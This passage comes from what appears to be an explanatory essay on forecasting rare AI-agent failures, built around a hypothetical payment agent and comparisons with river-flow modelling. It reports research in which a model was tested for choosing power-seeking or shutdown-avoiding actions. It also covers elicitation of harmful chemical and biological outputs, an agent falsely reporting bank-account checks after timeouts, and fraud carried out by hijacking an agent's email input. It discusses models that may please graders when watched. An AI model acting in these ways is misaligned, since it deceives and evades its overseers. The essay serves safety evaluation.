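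Suppose the top 1 percent of queries begins at *p* = 0.000001 and the top 0.1 percent at 0.0001. Between the two, −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. A straight line in the score means that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Riskiest queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | 0.01% |
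| Top 0.01% | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A test of 1,000 queries, with one reply to each, would almost certainly have shown no failure. Yet the riskiest of 100,000 queries should fail about once in 60 attempts. The misprinted formula would have put that failure rate at 99.6 percent. Extending a line through the logarithms of *p* would also have given a wrong estimate, because *p* rises a hundredfold at each step and the line would reach 100 percent in the last row.

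Overall risk depends on every query, not only the riskiest one. If each of the company's 120,000 yearly requests had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mix-up, no single request would look dangerous, but the chance of at least one mix-up in the year would be 70 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, drawing each query's probability from the test results or, for the rarest queries, from the extended line.

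### How well the line predicts

For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to a small sample of these queries and compared its forecast with the highest elicitation probability in a much larger sample. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

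Over a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 queries, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50×. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than 3,000× on average. An unlucky sample can badly tilt a line fitted to only ten scores.

The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low in 72 percent. (The name is log-normal because the bell curve describes the logarithm of −ln *p*.) Most queries are harmless, so the curve's shape depends mostly on them and it is a poor guide to the dangerous few. The line tends to forecast too high, which is the better error for a safety forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to the ranking convention, which on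 average makes the highest scores look slightly more common than they are and so usually pushes the extended line up.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, though a model could reveal the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full replies per query and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have a probability above one half of producing the keyword. Another experiment is closer to the payment job because its users are not attackers. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different job instructions, such as assisting in sales or medicine, and tested whether it would choose an action that increased its own power or avoided a shutdown. The line was again more accurate than the bell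 curve, with an average error of 5 percentage points against 12. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it has access to a database.

### Why the line can't forecast a new regime alone

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they study a change in the number of queries, not their kind. If the payment company fits the line to 10,000 support conversations and extends it to 120,000, the forecast covers the riskiest of 120,000 support conversations. In those conversations, the agent never has a chance to put a bank account number in the wrong record. Fitting the line to more support conversations would make it steadier, but it still wouldn't forecast that error.

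The archived payment requests do come from the new job, so the company can apply the method to them. But the resulting estimate has the same weakness as the replay, because clerks may write differently to an agent. Angell and colleagues show how much wording can matter. They had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B had a 0.02 percent chance of complying. The riskiest rewrite asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", and the chance rose more than 2,000-fold, to 45 percent, though the user wanted the same thing. This was the worst of 25 versions, so an ordinary change of wording will usually matter less.

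Even when test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, the line can miss a rare cause of failure. Suppose one payment request in 20,000 comes from a fraudster who has taken over a clerk's email account. The company should expect about six a year, but an archive of 3,000 requests has only a 14 percent chance of containing one. If it contains none, the line is fitted only to honest requests and gives no information about fraudulent ones.

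Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors in data from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, about eight times as many, and their forecast was roughly 60 times too low. They had split the prompts at random, so a change in use can't explain the error.

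To fix this, they train the model so that its highest scores follow the line, while discouraging it from doing so by becoming riskier. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The payment company can't use this method because it doesn't control the model's training, and the developer would need examples of the rare kind of request to train on.

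### Making failures happen more often

To fit the line, the company needs the elicitation probability of each of its riskiest requests. If a request fails once in 100,000 attempts, estimating that rate by repeating the request takes about a million attempts. Several methods published in 2026 are meant to require fewer.

Importance sampling draws replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each failure counts for

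weight = probability of the reply under the real model ÷ its probability under the altered copy

Suppose the altered copy produces 50 failures in 500 replies, and each of those 50 replies is 1,000 times as likely under the copy as under the real model. Each failure therefore gets a weight of 0.001, so the estimated failure rate for the real model is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. 500 replies from the real model would probably have contained no failures.

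Angell and colleagues make the copy by steering. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to its activity while it writes. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They needed the model's weights, examples of the unsafe behavior, and a judge model to recognize it. Their reference values came from 10,000 replies per request, so the comparison can't confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000.

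They also used their estimates to forecast risk on unseen requests, with good results. But they split the 7,725 rewrites at random, so nearly every original request must have had versions on both sides of the split. That makes the test easy, as with random splits of gauges or tasks, and the results support forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests more than about new requests.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain the copy instead of steering it, which lets them estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. They tested events as rare as 1 in a billion, such as a particular word fragment appearing in a short text, and could check their estimates against accurate reference values calculated from the model's word probabilities. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 samples from a trained copy usually gave an estimate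 within a factor of about 15. Including training, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. For a sequence of three common words with a probability of 0.26 percent, though, it was only about one-sixtieth as efficient as direct sampling.

The method needs the model's weights and a signal to guide training. When the target is a word, the signal is that word's probability, but nobody has an equally good signal for "the agent confused two employees". The tests also used two small models and texts of at most 50 word fragments. A reply's importance weight is a product over all its fragments, so small mismatches compound, and a 30-step payment task may contain thousands of fragments.

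More worryingly, importance sampling can give a stable estimate that is wrong. Suppose the real agent causes mix-ups either by misreading a name or by reusing an account number from an earlier task, but the altered copy has learned only to misread names. The estimate will then miss nearly all the mix-ups caused by reused numbers. Repeating it will give much the same answer, because the copy almost never reuses a number. Yang and colleagues penalize a copy for concentrating on a few ways of failing, but they acknowledge that this can't recover failures the signal doesn't detect.

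*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general framework that explores rare outputs by altering texts step by step. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000. That comparison comes from a competing team and used a limited computing budget.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates failure rates without altering the model. The method starts many replies at once, pauses them at intervals, copies those that seem to be heading for failure and drops some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 half-finished replies look suspicious. The method might replace them with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 2 percent, so each copy counts for 0.04 percent. If 10 of the copies and none of the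 other replies end in failure, the estimate is 0.4 percent. The estimate is correct on average whatever rule is used to pick out suspicious replies, but a poor rule makes it vary widely between runs.

The method can be erratic even with a good rule. For toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions were about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but the spread between runs was larger than the estimate. The method's main advantage is that old samples can be reused when the definition of failure changes. After Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity, reusing the old samples gave errors of a few percent, while estimates from altered models were about 60 percent too low. A company still arguing about what counts as a mix-up may care more about this than about efficiency. To use the method on an agent, the company would have to copy the sandboxed database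 along with each half-finished task.

### Estimating rare failures without the weights

Most companies rent their models and can see only what goes in and what comes out. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation called RareTrap, which varies the prompt instead of the reply. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers estimated the probability that a random prompt would set off a response of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). They generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 100 with the longest responses, and made small changes to those until they had 1,000 prompts that all produced long responses. After three rounds of this, about a third of the prompts produced responses of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The method used 3,700 prompts,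 and sampling that many directly would have found about one response of that length.

The paper's summary mentions estimates from as few as 200 prompts, but in those cases at least a tenth of the prompts triggered the behavior, so it was not rare. Where Eshra and colleagues checked the method against direct sampling, the results agreed. But the prompts are strings of tokens that a formula picks with the help of a small language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by as much as a factor of 100. The researchers say that their results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

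The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. Response length rises gradually, but a mix-up either happens or doesn't, so the company would have to find intermediate signs, such as the AI opening the wrong employee's record and then closing it.

These methods also complicate the scoring of forecasts. If an estimate is zero and the true rate is not, the multiplicative error is infinite. Squared relative error, by contrast, is too lenient on underestimates. Yang and colleagues point out that it never exceeds 1 for an estimate that is too low but is 81 for one that is ten times too high, so a forecaster who always says zero can score well. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate. For wrong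 bank accounts, the company would presumably penalize underestimates much more.

### An estimate for the payment job

If the payment company has no access to the weights, it can still run its archived requests repeatedly in the sandbox. It might give each of the 3,000 requests to the agent 20 times, pick the 100 in which the agent most often opened a wrong record, and run those another 1,000 times each. This takes 160,000 runs, while running every request 1,000 times would take 3 million. The company should calculate the probabilities from the later runs only, since some requests will have been picked by chance. If at least ten of the 100 requests produce mix-ups, it can fit the line and extend it to a year's requests. If fewer do, it has too few points and should report an upper limit instead. A request with no mix-up in 1,000 runs could still have a mix-up probability of 0.3 percent.

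The archive probably contains no fraudulent requests, so the company can write 200 of them, modeled on past fraud cases, and run the agent on those. If the agent changes the account number in 60, it fails on 30 percent of such requests, and with six a year the company should expect about two successful frauds. Both the failure rate and the number of requests a year are rough estimates, because real fraudsters may write better emails than the company's staff and may send more of them once they learn that an agent reads the inbox.

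## Combine learned patterns with known mechanisms

So far, the payment company's forecasts have all extended patterns in data, such as the average of four rates or a line through the ten riskiest requests. The company also knows things about the job that don't come from counting failures. For example, the agent has no tool for releasing a payment, so it can't release one, however it behaved in other jobs. A structural prior is an assumption like this, which limits the possible forecasts before anyone looks at the data.

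Traditional river models consist mostly of structural priors. For example, a leaking bucket can't release more water than has entered it, whatever the value of *a*. Neural networks that make almost no such assumptions have recently predicted river flow better than the traditional models, so hydrologists have had to work out what the old assumptions are still useful for.

### Networks that learn from hundreds of basins

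Most of these networks are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a series of inputs one step at a time and keep a running memory. For a river, the inputs are usually a year of daily weather and the basin's descriptors, and the output is the flow on the last day. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches the flow records of all the training basins at once, without anyone programming in that snow melts or that soil holds water.

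In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) tested LSTMs on 531 US basins, always predicting flow in basins excluded from training. They mainly compared the LSTMs with a traditional model calibrated separately to each basin on 15 years of its own daily flow. The median NSE was 0.69 for the LSTMs, 0.64 for the calibrated model and 0.58 for the US National Water Model. It is remarkable that the LSTMs outperformed the calibrated model without local flow records, because moving a model to another basin sharply lowered its score in the French test described earlier.

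The gap depends on which traditional model is used for comparison, and a different one might have narrowed or even reversed it. Arsenault, Martel and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Continuous streamflow prediction in ungauged basins*, and they tested a larger set of traditional models on 148 catchments in northeastern North America. They combined three hydrological models with six ways of borrowing parameters from the nearest or most similar catchments. Leaving out one catchment at a time, they got median scores between 0.58 and 0.63 for the 18 combinations and 0.78 for an LSTM. Choosing the best of the 18 combinations for each catchment in hindsight would have raised the median to only 0.66. In about three-quarters of the catchments, the LSTM also did at least as well as a model calibrated on that catchment's own record, which had the advantage of being scored on the same years it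 was fitted to.

The test conditions favored the network. The catchments lie in one part of the continent and some overlap, so the training data usually included catchments much like the withheld one. Arsenault and colleagues also chose the network's structure by trial and error on the same hold-out tests, which leaks some information from the tests into the design. This probably matters little, because the other structures they tried also beat the hydrological models in almost all cases.

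Networks become more accurate when they are trained on many basins, but traditional models get much worse when hydrologists calibrate them for many basins together (Kratzert and Nearing, 2019). In the leaking bucket model, if one valley needs an *a* of 0.10 and another needs 0.30, a shared value of 0.20 is wrong for both. A network's response can depend on slope, dryness and season, so the second valley gives it more to learn from. One river's record may contain only two or three severe droughts, but the records of 500 rivers contain hundreds. According to *Challenges and opportunities of ML and explainable AI in large-sample hydrology*, a review, the most accurate networks need varied data from at least hundreds of basins, even if the user cares about only a small region.

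Building known structure into a model partly makes up for missing data. Arsenault and colleagues cite a comparison in which a traditional model had gained nearly all it could from three years of flow records, while two kinds of neural network were still improving after 14 years. A forecaster with little data therefore has more reason to use a bucket model than a forecaster with data from a whole continent.

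### A ceiling below the largest recorded flood

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments and found that the networks could not predict a flow above 73 millimeters a day, although the training data included a flood of 183 millimeters a day. A bridge designed using the networks' predictions could therefore be far too low for a flood that was in the training data.

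The limit follows from how an LSTM calculates. Each of these networks has 64 memory cells, and every day each cell does two sums:

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × *g*

output = *o* × tanh(new memory)

*g* is a summary of the day's input, between −1 and 1. The gates *f*, *i* and *o* are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates each day. The gate *f* sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps, and *i* sets how much of the new input it lets in. The cell resembles a bucket that keeps most of its water and takes in some rain, except that the rain it doesn't take in can drop out of the calculation. tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(10) is practically 1.

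The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the 64 outputs plus a constant *b*. No output can go beyond −1 or 1, so the flow can never exceed

ceiling = *b* + |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₆₄|

where the *w*s are the weights. Training fixes the weights, and after that no storm can raise the ceiling. The figure of 73 is the average ceiling of five such networks.

Training could have produced larger weights, but only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01 percent of the total, had flows above 73 millimeters. Baste and colleagues aren't certain why the networks failed to fit those days. One possibility is that water usually travels through the ground but mostly runs over the surface in an extreme flood. Fitting those few days would then require different weights, which could make the predictions worse on all the others.

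To see how the networks respond to unprecedented rain, Baste and colleagues took 201 days of heavy rain in 25 of the catchments and replaced the recorded rain with the storm expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest flow the networks predicted was 60 millimeters, in response to 304 millimeters of rain in one day. It stayed at 60 even with 1,000 millimeters a day for several days, which no Swiss storm would produce. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm brought 39 percent more rain than the 50-year storm, but the predicted flow rose by only 6 percent. Hydrologists would instead expect a larger share of each further millimeter to reach the river as a storm grows, because more of the ground fills with water.

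The tanh function explains only part of this. In the one-day storms, at most 50 to 75 percent of the cells came within a tenth of their limit, and heavier rain barely changed that share. The gates explain the rest, because in most of these storms either the *i* gate closed and kept the new rain out of the memory, or the *f* gate dropped and erased much of what the memory held about earlier weather.

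Larger networks did better but did not solve the problem. With 256 cells, the ceiling rose to 120 millimeters and the highest predicted flow in the storm tests rose to 75. Adding 531 US basins to the training data raised the ceiling to 194 and the highest predicted flow to 110, but the largest flood in the expanded training data was 299. Penalizing the largest errors more heavily raised the ceiling to about 101, but predictions for the test storms did not improve correspondingly, and the median score on ordinary flows fell from 0.84 to 0.75.

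Nobody knows the true flow in these storms, because they never happened. Baste and colleagues also changed the rain without adjusting temperature or sunshine to match. Their test therefore shows that the networks respond implausibly, but it doesn't measure the size of their error. The 183-millimeter flood was real, though, and the networks could not have predicted it from any weather data.

The usual tests would not have revealed the ceiling. On data from later years in the same catchments, the LSTMs scored a median of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a model with more physics built in. They were also slightly more accurate on the 201 days when Baste and colleagues left the real rainfall unchanged.

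### Descriptors as name tags

A network given each basin's forest cover and soil type might learn that trees use water and leave less for the river. Or it might use these descriptors only to identify individual basins, learning, for example, that floods arrive late in the one with 63 percent forest and sandy soil. Both approaches can fit the training basins about equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality, but only the first helps in a new basin.

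Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025), in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, trained three versions of an LSTM on the 531 US basins. All three received daily weather. One also received 27 descriptors of each basin, such as elevation and soil type, another received the averages and standard deviations of each basin's weather instead, and the third received only the daily weather. The descriptors improved predictions considerably in the training basins, but most of that advantage disappeared in withheld basins, where the three versions scored between about 0.64 and 0.69. The version with weather statistics did almost as well as the one with descriptors in both tests, so the weather data already contained much of what the descriptors contributed.

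The researchers then changed the descriptors to simulate cutting down half the forest. They chose 63 catchments where this should increase the flow, since field experiments have found that rivers carry more water after deforestation. The predicted flow rose by 6.9 percent on average, but it fell in 43 percent of the catchments, a response the field experiments had never recorded. The result also varied with the random numbers used to start training, and only two of five networks showed a clear increase.

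Heudorfer and colleagues conclude that the networks make only limited physical use of descriptors. They still advise including all of them, because the networks given all of them predicted best, even in withheld basins. That advice suits a hydrologist who needs tomorrow's flow, but it is less suitable for predicting what will happen if a timber company clears the valley, because that prediction depends on what the network has learned about forests.

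The payment company's question is of the second kind, since the company wants to know what will happen when the agent gets different tools and less supervision. Any method fitted to four regimes can use each row of the descriptor table merely to identify the regime, because no two regimes have the same row. The company can use the forest test to look for this problem. It takes the description of a tested regime, raises the number of checks per task from 1 to 16, changes nothing else and sees whether the forecast rises. If the forecast falls, the method hasn't learned anything useful about checks. A rise is weaker evidence that it has, since the river networks got the direction right in more than half of the catchments.

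### A bucket inside the network

Hybrid models combine physical equations with a neural network. *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions* (Feng, Beck and colleagues, 2023) tested a hybrid in which the network predicts the parameters of HBV, a traditional model with separate stores for snow, soil water and groundwater. HBV, rather than the network, then calculates the flow. The hybrid runs sixteen copies of HBV side by side with different parameters, to represent the different parts of a basin, and averages their results.

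Training doesn't require knowing the correct parameters. The software compares the predicted flow with the recorded flow, works backwards through HBV's equations to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and adjusts the network accordingly. In the best version, two of the parameters can change daily, for example as the soil dries out.

The leaking bucket's equations account for all the rain, even if the network sets *a* poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers and no evaporation, that the bucket holds 100 millimeters of water and the network sets *a* to 0.3. On the day of a 300-millimeter storm, 30 millimeters run out, which leaves 370. The next day's flow is 0.3 × 370, or 111 millimeters. If the storm brings 600 millimeters instead, the next day's flow is 201.

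Baste and colleagues ran their test storms through a hybrid of the same design. In the three most responsive catchments, its predicted flow rose by 51 percent when the rain rose by 39 percent. Its highest prediction was 144 millimeters, and its predictions showed no sign of leveling off. The LSTM inside the hybrid saturated much as the others had, so the parameters stopped changing, but the buckets kept filling. The hybrid's response was nearly linear, which is more plausible than a plateau, but its predictions may still be too low if soaked ground sheds a growing share of the rain.

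Feng and colleagues tested prediction in new places by withholding a random tenth of the US basins at a time, and then by withholding each of seven regions in turn. They ran some of the models twice, once with the Maurer weather dataset and once with Daymet. The table gives median NSE.

| Weather data | Withheld | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer | Random basins | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Maurer | Whole regions | 0.55 | 0.59 |
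| Daymet | Random basins | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Daymet | Whole regions | 0.55 | 0.62 |

With neighbors in the training data, the two kinds of model were about equally good. The hybrid's advantage grew when the neighbors were gone.

The difference was larger for trends. Feng and colleagues calculated how fast the flow in each basin had risen or fallen over ten years, then measured how much of the variation in these trends between basins each model explained. For average flow, the LSTM explained 87 percent with random basins withheld but only 64 percent with whole regions withheld. For high flows, it fell from 76 to 27 percent. The hybrid stayed at about 88 percent for average flow and 77 percent for high flows in both tests. The LSTM mostly erred by underestimating the increase in basins that were getting much wetter, a milder form of the plateau in the Swiss storms. The hybrid had no such advantage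 for low flows, and Feng and colleagues suspect that HBV's treatment of groundwater is too simple.

Feng and colleagues attribute the hybrid's strength to how little freedom it has. Slope or soil type can affect every step of an LSTM's calculation but only the parameters of the hybrid, so the hybrid's network has to learn a simpler relation, which is more likely to hold elsewhere. The parameters that the network assigned to a region hardly changed when they removed that region from the training data. The hybrid also estimated evaporation, which it had not been trained to do. The median correlation between its estimates and satellite estimates was about 0.84, and withholding whole regions barely lowered it, which is good evidence that the hybrid had learned something about where the water goes.

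A more carefully trained LSTM might have come closer to the hybrid's scores in the table, because Feng and colleagues saved computation by using only ten years of data and not averaging several networks. In two regions in the middle of the country, the hybrid had no clear advantage. A simpler hybrid, whose parameters stayed the same every day, scored 0.56 on withheld regions with the Maurer data, barely above the LSTM's 0.55. It conserved water just as strictly as the better version, so conservation alone can't explain the better version's advantage.

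### When the physics gets in the way

Feng and colleagues tested their models in new places, while Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, tested theirs on larger floods in the same places. They trained an LSTM and a hybrid on years in which each of 531 rivers had stayed below its five-year flood, then tested both on years with larger floods. They also calibrated a standalone HBV model to each basin.

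Over the test years, the LSTM scored a median of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and HBV 0.64. The three were much closer on flood peaks. The LSTM was slightly ahead on floods up to the 25-year level, and beyond that the gap between it and the hybrid was smaller than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. For the rarest floods, the errors were close to 60 percent, too large for any of the models to be much use.

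The averages are similar, but each model did better in a different region. In a wet part of the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better on floods beyond the 100-year level. This LSTM couldn't predict more than about 84 millimeters a day, and seven of the ten worst-predicted basins there had floods above that ceiling. The ceiling mattered more in this test than it would in practice because the large floods had been left out of training. In the dry center of the country, the LSTM tended to do better. HBV sends all water through a store before it reaches the river, but in dry country, water from a short, violent storm can run straight off the surface. HBV's equations have no route for that water, and the hybrid's network can't add one by changing the parameters.

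Conserving water can also make predictions worse if the measurements are wrong. In two of the largest floods in the data, both in Oregon, the recorded outflow exceeded the recorded rainfall. The rain data may have been too low, or old snow may have melted. The hybrid badly underestimated both floods. If a storm drops 100 millimeters but the records show only 70, a model that conserves water can account for only 70, while an LSTM can learn that storms in that basin produce more flow than expected from the recorded rain. Feng and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same effect. Switching from Maurer to Daymet raised the hybrid's score on random basins by 0.05 and the LSTM's by only 0.01, perhaps because the Maurer rainfall is more biased. They note that researchers still disagree about how much such biases matter.

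Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested conservation in a purer form, specifying nothing about snow, soil or groundwater. They changed the LSTM so that its memory cells held amounts of water. Rain had to stay in a cell, leave as river flow, or leave through a single term that covered evaporation and all other losses. After training on years without large floods, this version predicted years with large floods less accurately than the standard LSTM. The difference was small in more ordinary test periods.

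The paper has a correction, and later descriptions of how the networks compare with traditional models are more cautious than the original. Frame and colleagues report that both networks stayed relatively accurate in extreme events compared with two traditional models. Baste and colleagues describe the ordinary LSTM as better than one of the two in the most extreme events and slightly worse than the other. The harm from adding mass balance is a separate finding, which Baste and colleagues also take as a sign that conserving water is not enough.

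This is compatible with the hybrid's success in withheld regions. The hybrid has a fixed set of stores with fixed rules for emptying them, which keeps its response to unfamiliar inputs reasonable. Frame and colleagues' network had to conserve water but had few other constraints on how it moved water around. It therefore had the main drawback of conservation, the inability to correct faulty rain data, without the rules that seem to have helped the hybrid.

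A structural prior is most useful when it remains true in the new setting and determines how the forecast should change. It does harm when it omits a real causal path or when the forecaster has mismeasured one of its quantities.

### Why AI predictors need varied regimes

The trained predictors of AI behavior that have published scores outside their training domain resemble the LSTM more than the hybrid. The predictor of world-model errors that failed outside its online store had plenty of data from that one store, like a hydrological model trained on a long record from a single basin. The small neural network for detecting hijacked agents lost its lead over a simpler detector in withheld domains, perhaps because the simpler detector had less capacity to learn patterns specific to each domain, just as the hybrid has less freedom than the LSTM.

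*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* is more encouraging, but its forecaster was also trained on the withheld datasets. That makes it more like a network trained on many basins and then given a short local record.

A developer with graded records from hundreds of customers could try to do for AI what Kratzert and colleagues did for rivers. It would have to withhold whole groups of similar customers to find out whether the predictor had learned more than how to tell customers apart. The payment company has only four regimes, too few for a network to learn much from, so it needs to get as much as it can from what it already knows about the job.

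### Facts about the payment system

The case for using structural priors for AI is an inference from work on rivers, and the candidate priors differ greatly in strength. The following might apply to the payment job.

| Assumption | What it limits | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no tool for releasing payments | It releases none itself | Its login has more rights than the description lists |
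| The database rejects malformed account numbers | The agent can't save one | A well-formed number can still belong to the wrong person |
| The agent can only misreport a lookup if there was something to look up | More lookups mean more chances for a false report | The agent reports a check that nobody asked for |
| The agent is careful with money | Nothing | It may be careful in some jobs and careless in others |

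The first row is the closest to a conservation law. It holds for every model, every user and every wording of a request, so the company can set the rate of that action to zero without any test data. But the row covers only that action, and the company cares about whether money leaves. The agent could use internal email to tell a clerk that a payment has been checked and is ready to go. If the clerk then releases it, the money leaves by a route missing from the model, like storm water that never passes through HBV's stores. The company should list the ways money could leave before it sets a rate to zero.

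The forecaster also has to check that the description of the agent's permissions is correct. If it says the agent can't release payments, but the agent uses a former administrator's login that still can, a forecast of zero is wrong. An engineer can test this in a few minutes by trying to release a payment with the agent's login in a copy of the system.

Weaker facts can still determine how a forecast should change. Suppose the company reads the logs of the 18 false reports from its replay of 3,000 archived requests, and finds that in every case the bank-account lookup had timed out. Each request needed one lookup, and 60 of the 3,000 lookups timed out. The company can then write the rate as a product:

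false reports per task = lookups per task × share that time out × share of timeouts followed by a false report

With the replay's figures, this is 1 × 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.006, the same 60 per 10,000 as before. The product is useful because the first two numbers come from the lookup service and the requests, and only the third depends on the agent's behavior. The third number therefore plays the same role as *a* in the bucket example. If the bank moves to a slower service on which 6 percent of lookups time out, the company can forecast 180 false reports per 10,000 tasks without running the agent again.

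That forecast is wrong if the product leaves out a cause. Suppose only 12 of the 18 false reports had followed a timeout, and in the other 6 the agent had skipped the lookup. Slower service would triple the rate of the first group from 40 to 120 per 10,000 and leave the second at 20, for a total of 140. Eighteen cases are too few to estimate the proportions precisely, but reading them would show that there are two causes.

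The same structure helps with messages that the archive lacked, in which a clerk asks for 40 changes at once. A predictor trained on single changes has no examples of such messages. Multiplying the rate of 0.006 false reports per change by 40 gives an average of 0.24 per message. If the lookups fail independently, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.994⁴⁰, or about 21 percent. If timeouts come in clusters, fewer messages will contain a false report, but those that do will contain more.

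This assumes that the agent responds to each timeout in a long message as it does in a short one. After 38 successful lookups and two timeouts, it may be more likely to write that it has verified everything, in which case the true figure would be higher. The company can test the assumption by writing 100 such messages, running them in the sandbox and seeing whether about 24 false reports appear.

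The last row of the table deserves much less weight, even if everyone who has worked with the agent agrees on it. They formed that impression in the tested regimes, so it mostly repeats data the company already has. Such impressions have also been badly wrong. In the rule-breaking benchmark described earlier, someone who had watched models prepare only the grant reports would have called them careful, but the models broke the rules far more often in the nearly identical journal task.

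A belief about the agent's character may justify moving the forecast from 60 to 50, but it shouldn't rule out 200. An account of what the agent's training rewarded could deserve more weight if it makes predictions about new situations and somebody has checked them.

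## Forecast which goal the model will pursue

The payment agent's low rate of false reports has at least two possible explanations. Training may have taught the agent to give people accurate information or to satisfy whoever grades its logs. Both lead to the same behavior as long as somebody is grading. Hydrologists face a similar problem, called equifinality, when several river models fit the same record.

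### Several models that fit one record

Suppose a basin receives 1,000 millimeters of rain in a typical year and its river carries away 600. In one model of the basin, 300 of the remaining 400 millimeters evaporate and 100 seep into deep rock. In another, 100 evaporate and 300 seep away. Both models match the measured river flow. If a warmer climate then raises evaporation by half, the flow is 450 millimeters in the first model and 550 in the second. One year of evaporation measurements would help us choose between the models, but thirty more years of flow data from the original climate would not.

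Freer and Beven (2001), in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling*, suggest that equifinality may be endemic to models of complex environmental systems, meaning that many sets of equations, and many parameter sets within each, may reproduce the observed behavior acceptably. Beven (2005) argues that hydrologists should take this possibility more seriously. Ordinary calibration keeps only the parameter set with the best score, so a difference in the third decimal place of the score could decide whether a water company plans for 450 millimeters or 550.

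Beven's alternative, Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), keeps every acceptable parameter set. The hydrologist draws perhaps 10,000 sets at random, runs the model with each and scores the results against the record. She discards the sets that score below a threshold, such as an NSE of 0.6, and weights the rest by their scores. Then she runs the model with the remaining sets under the new conditions and reports the weighted spread of the predictions.

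GLUE has been controversial among hydrologists for years, mainly for statistical reasons. The hydrologist chooses the threshold herself, and a stricter one usually gives a narrower range. The weights are a more serious problem. Suppose one parameter set scores 0.80 over ten years of daily flows and another scores 0.75. Weights of 0.80 and 0.75 treat the two as nearly equal, and would still do so after a hundred years of the same scores. In ordinary statistics, evidence accumulates. If the daily errors were independent and followed a bell curve, ten years of data would favor the better set by a factor of

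(0.25 ÷ 0.20)^(3,650 ÷ 2) ≈ 10¹⁷⁷

where 0.25 and 0.20 are the two sets' squared errors relative to the variation in the flow. Because GLUE's weights ignore this, a 90 percent range from GLUE need not contain the true flow nine times in ten.

One argument for GLUE is that the errors of river models are not independent. A rain gauge that misses one storm can spoil a week of predictions, and a faulty snowmelt equation causes the same error every spring. A factor of 10¹⁷⁷ therefore implies an absurd degree of confidence, especially when both sets could be wrong about evaporation. Beven proposed ways to make the method more rigorous while keeping the idea that many models can be acceptable.

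Someone forecasting an agent's behavior can use both sides of this argument. She should keep every goal that fits the tests and report how far the goals' predictions diverge, but she shouldn't treat that spread as a probability or count 10,000 nearly identical tests as 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. Applying equifinality to an agent's goals is an inference, though the two problems have the same form.

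### The coin at the end of the level

In this section, a goal is a description of behavior that helps predict a model's decisions. This definition leaves open whether the model has desires. Goal generalization is about which goal a trained model pursues in situations unlike those in its training.

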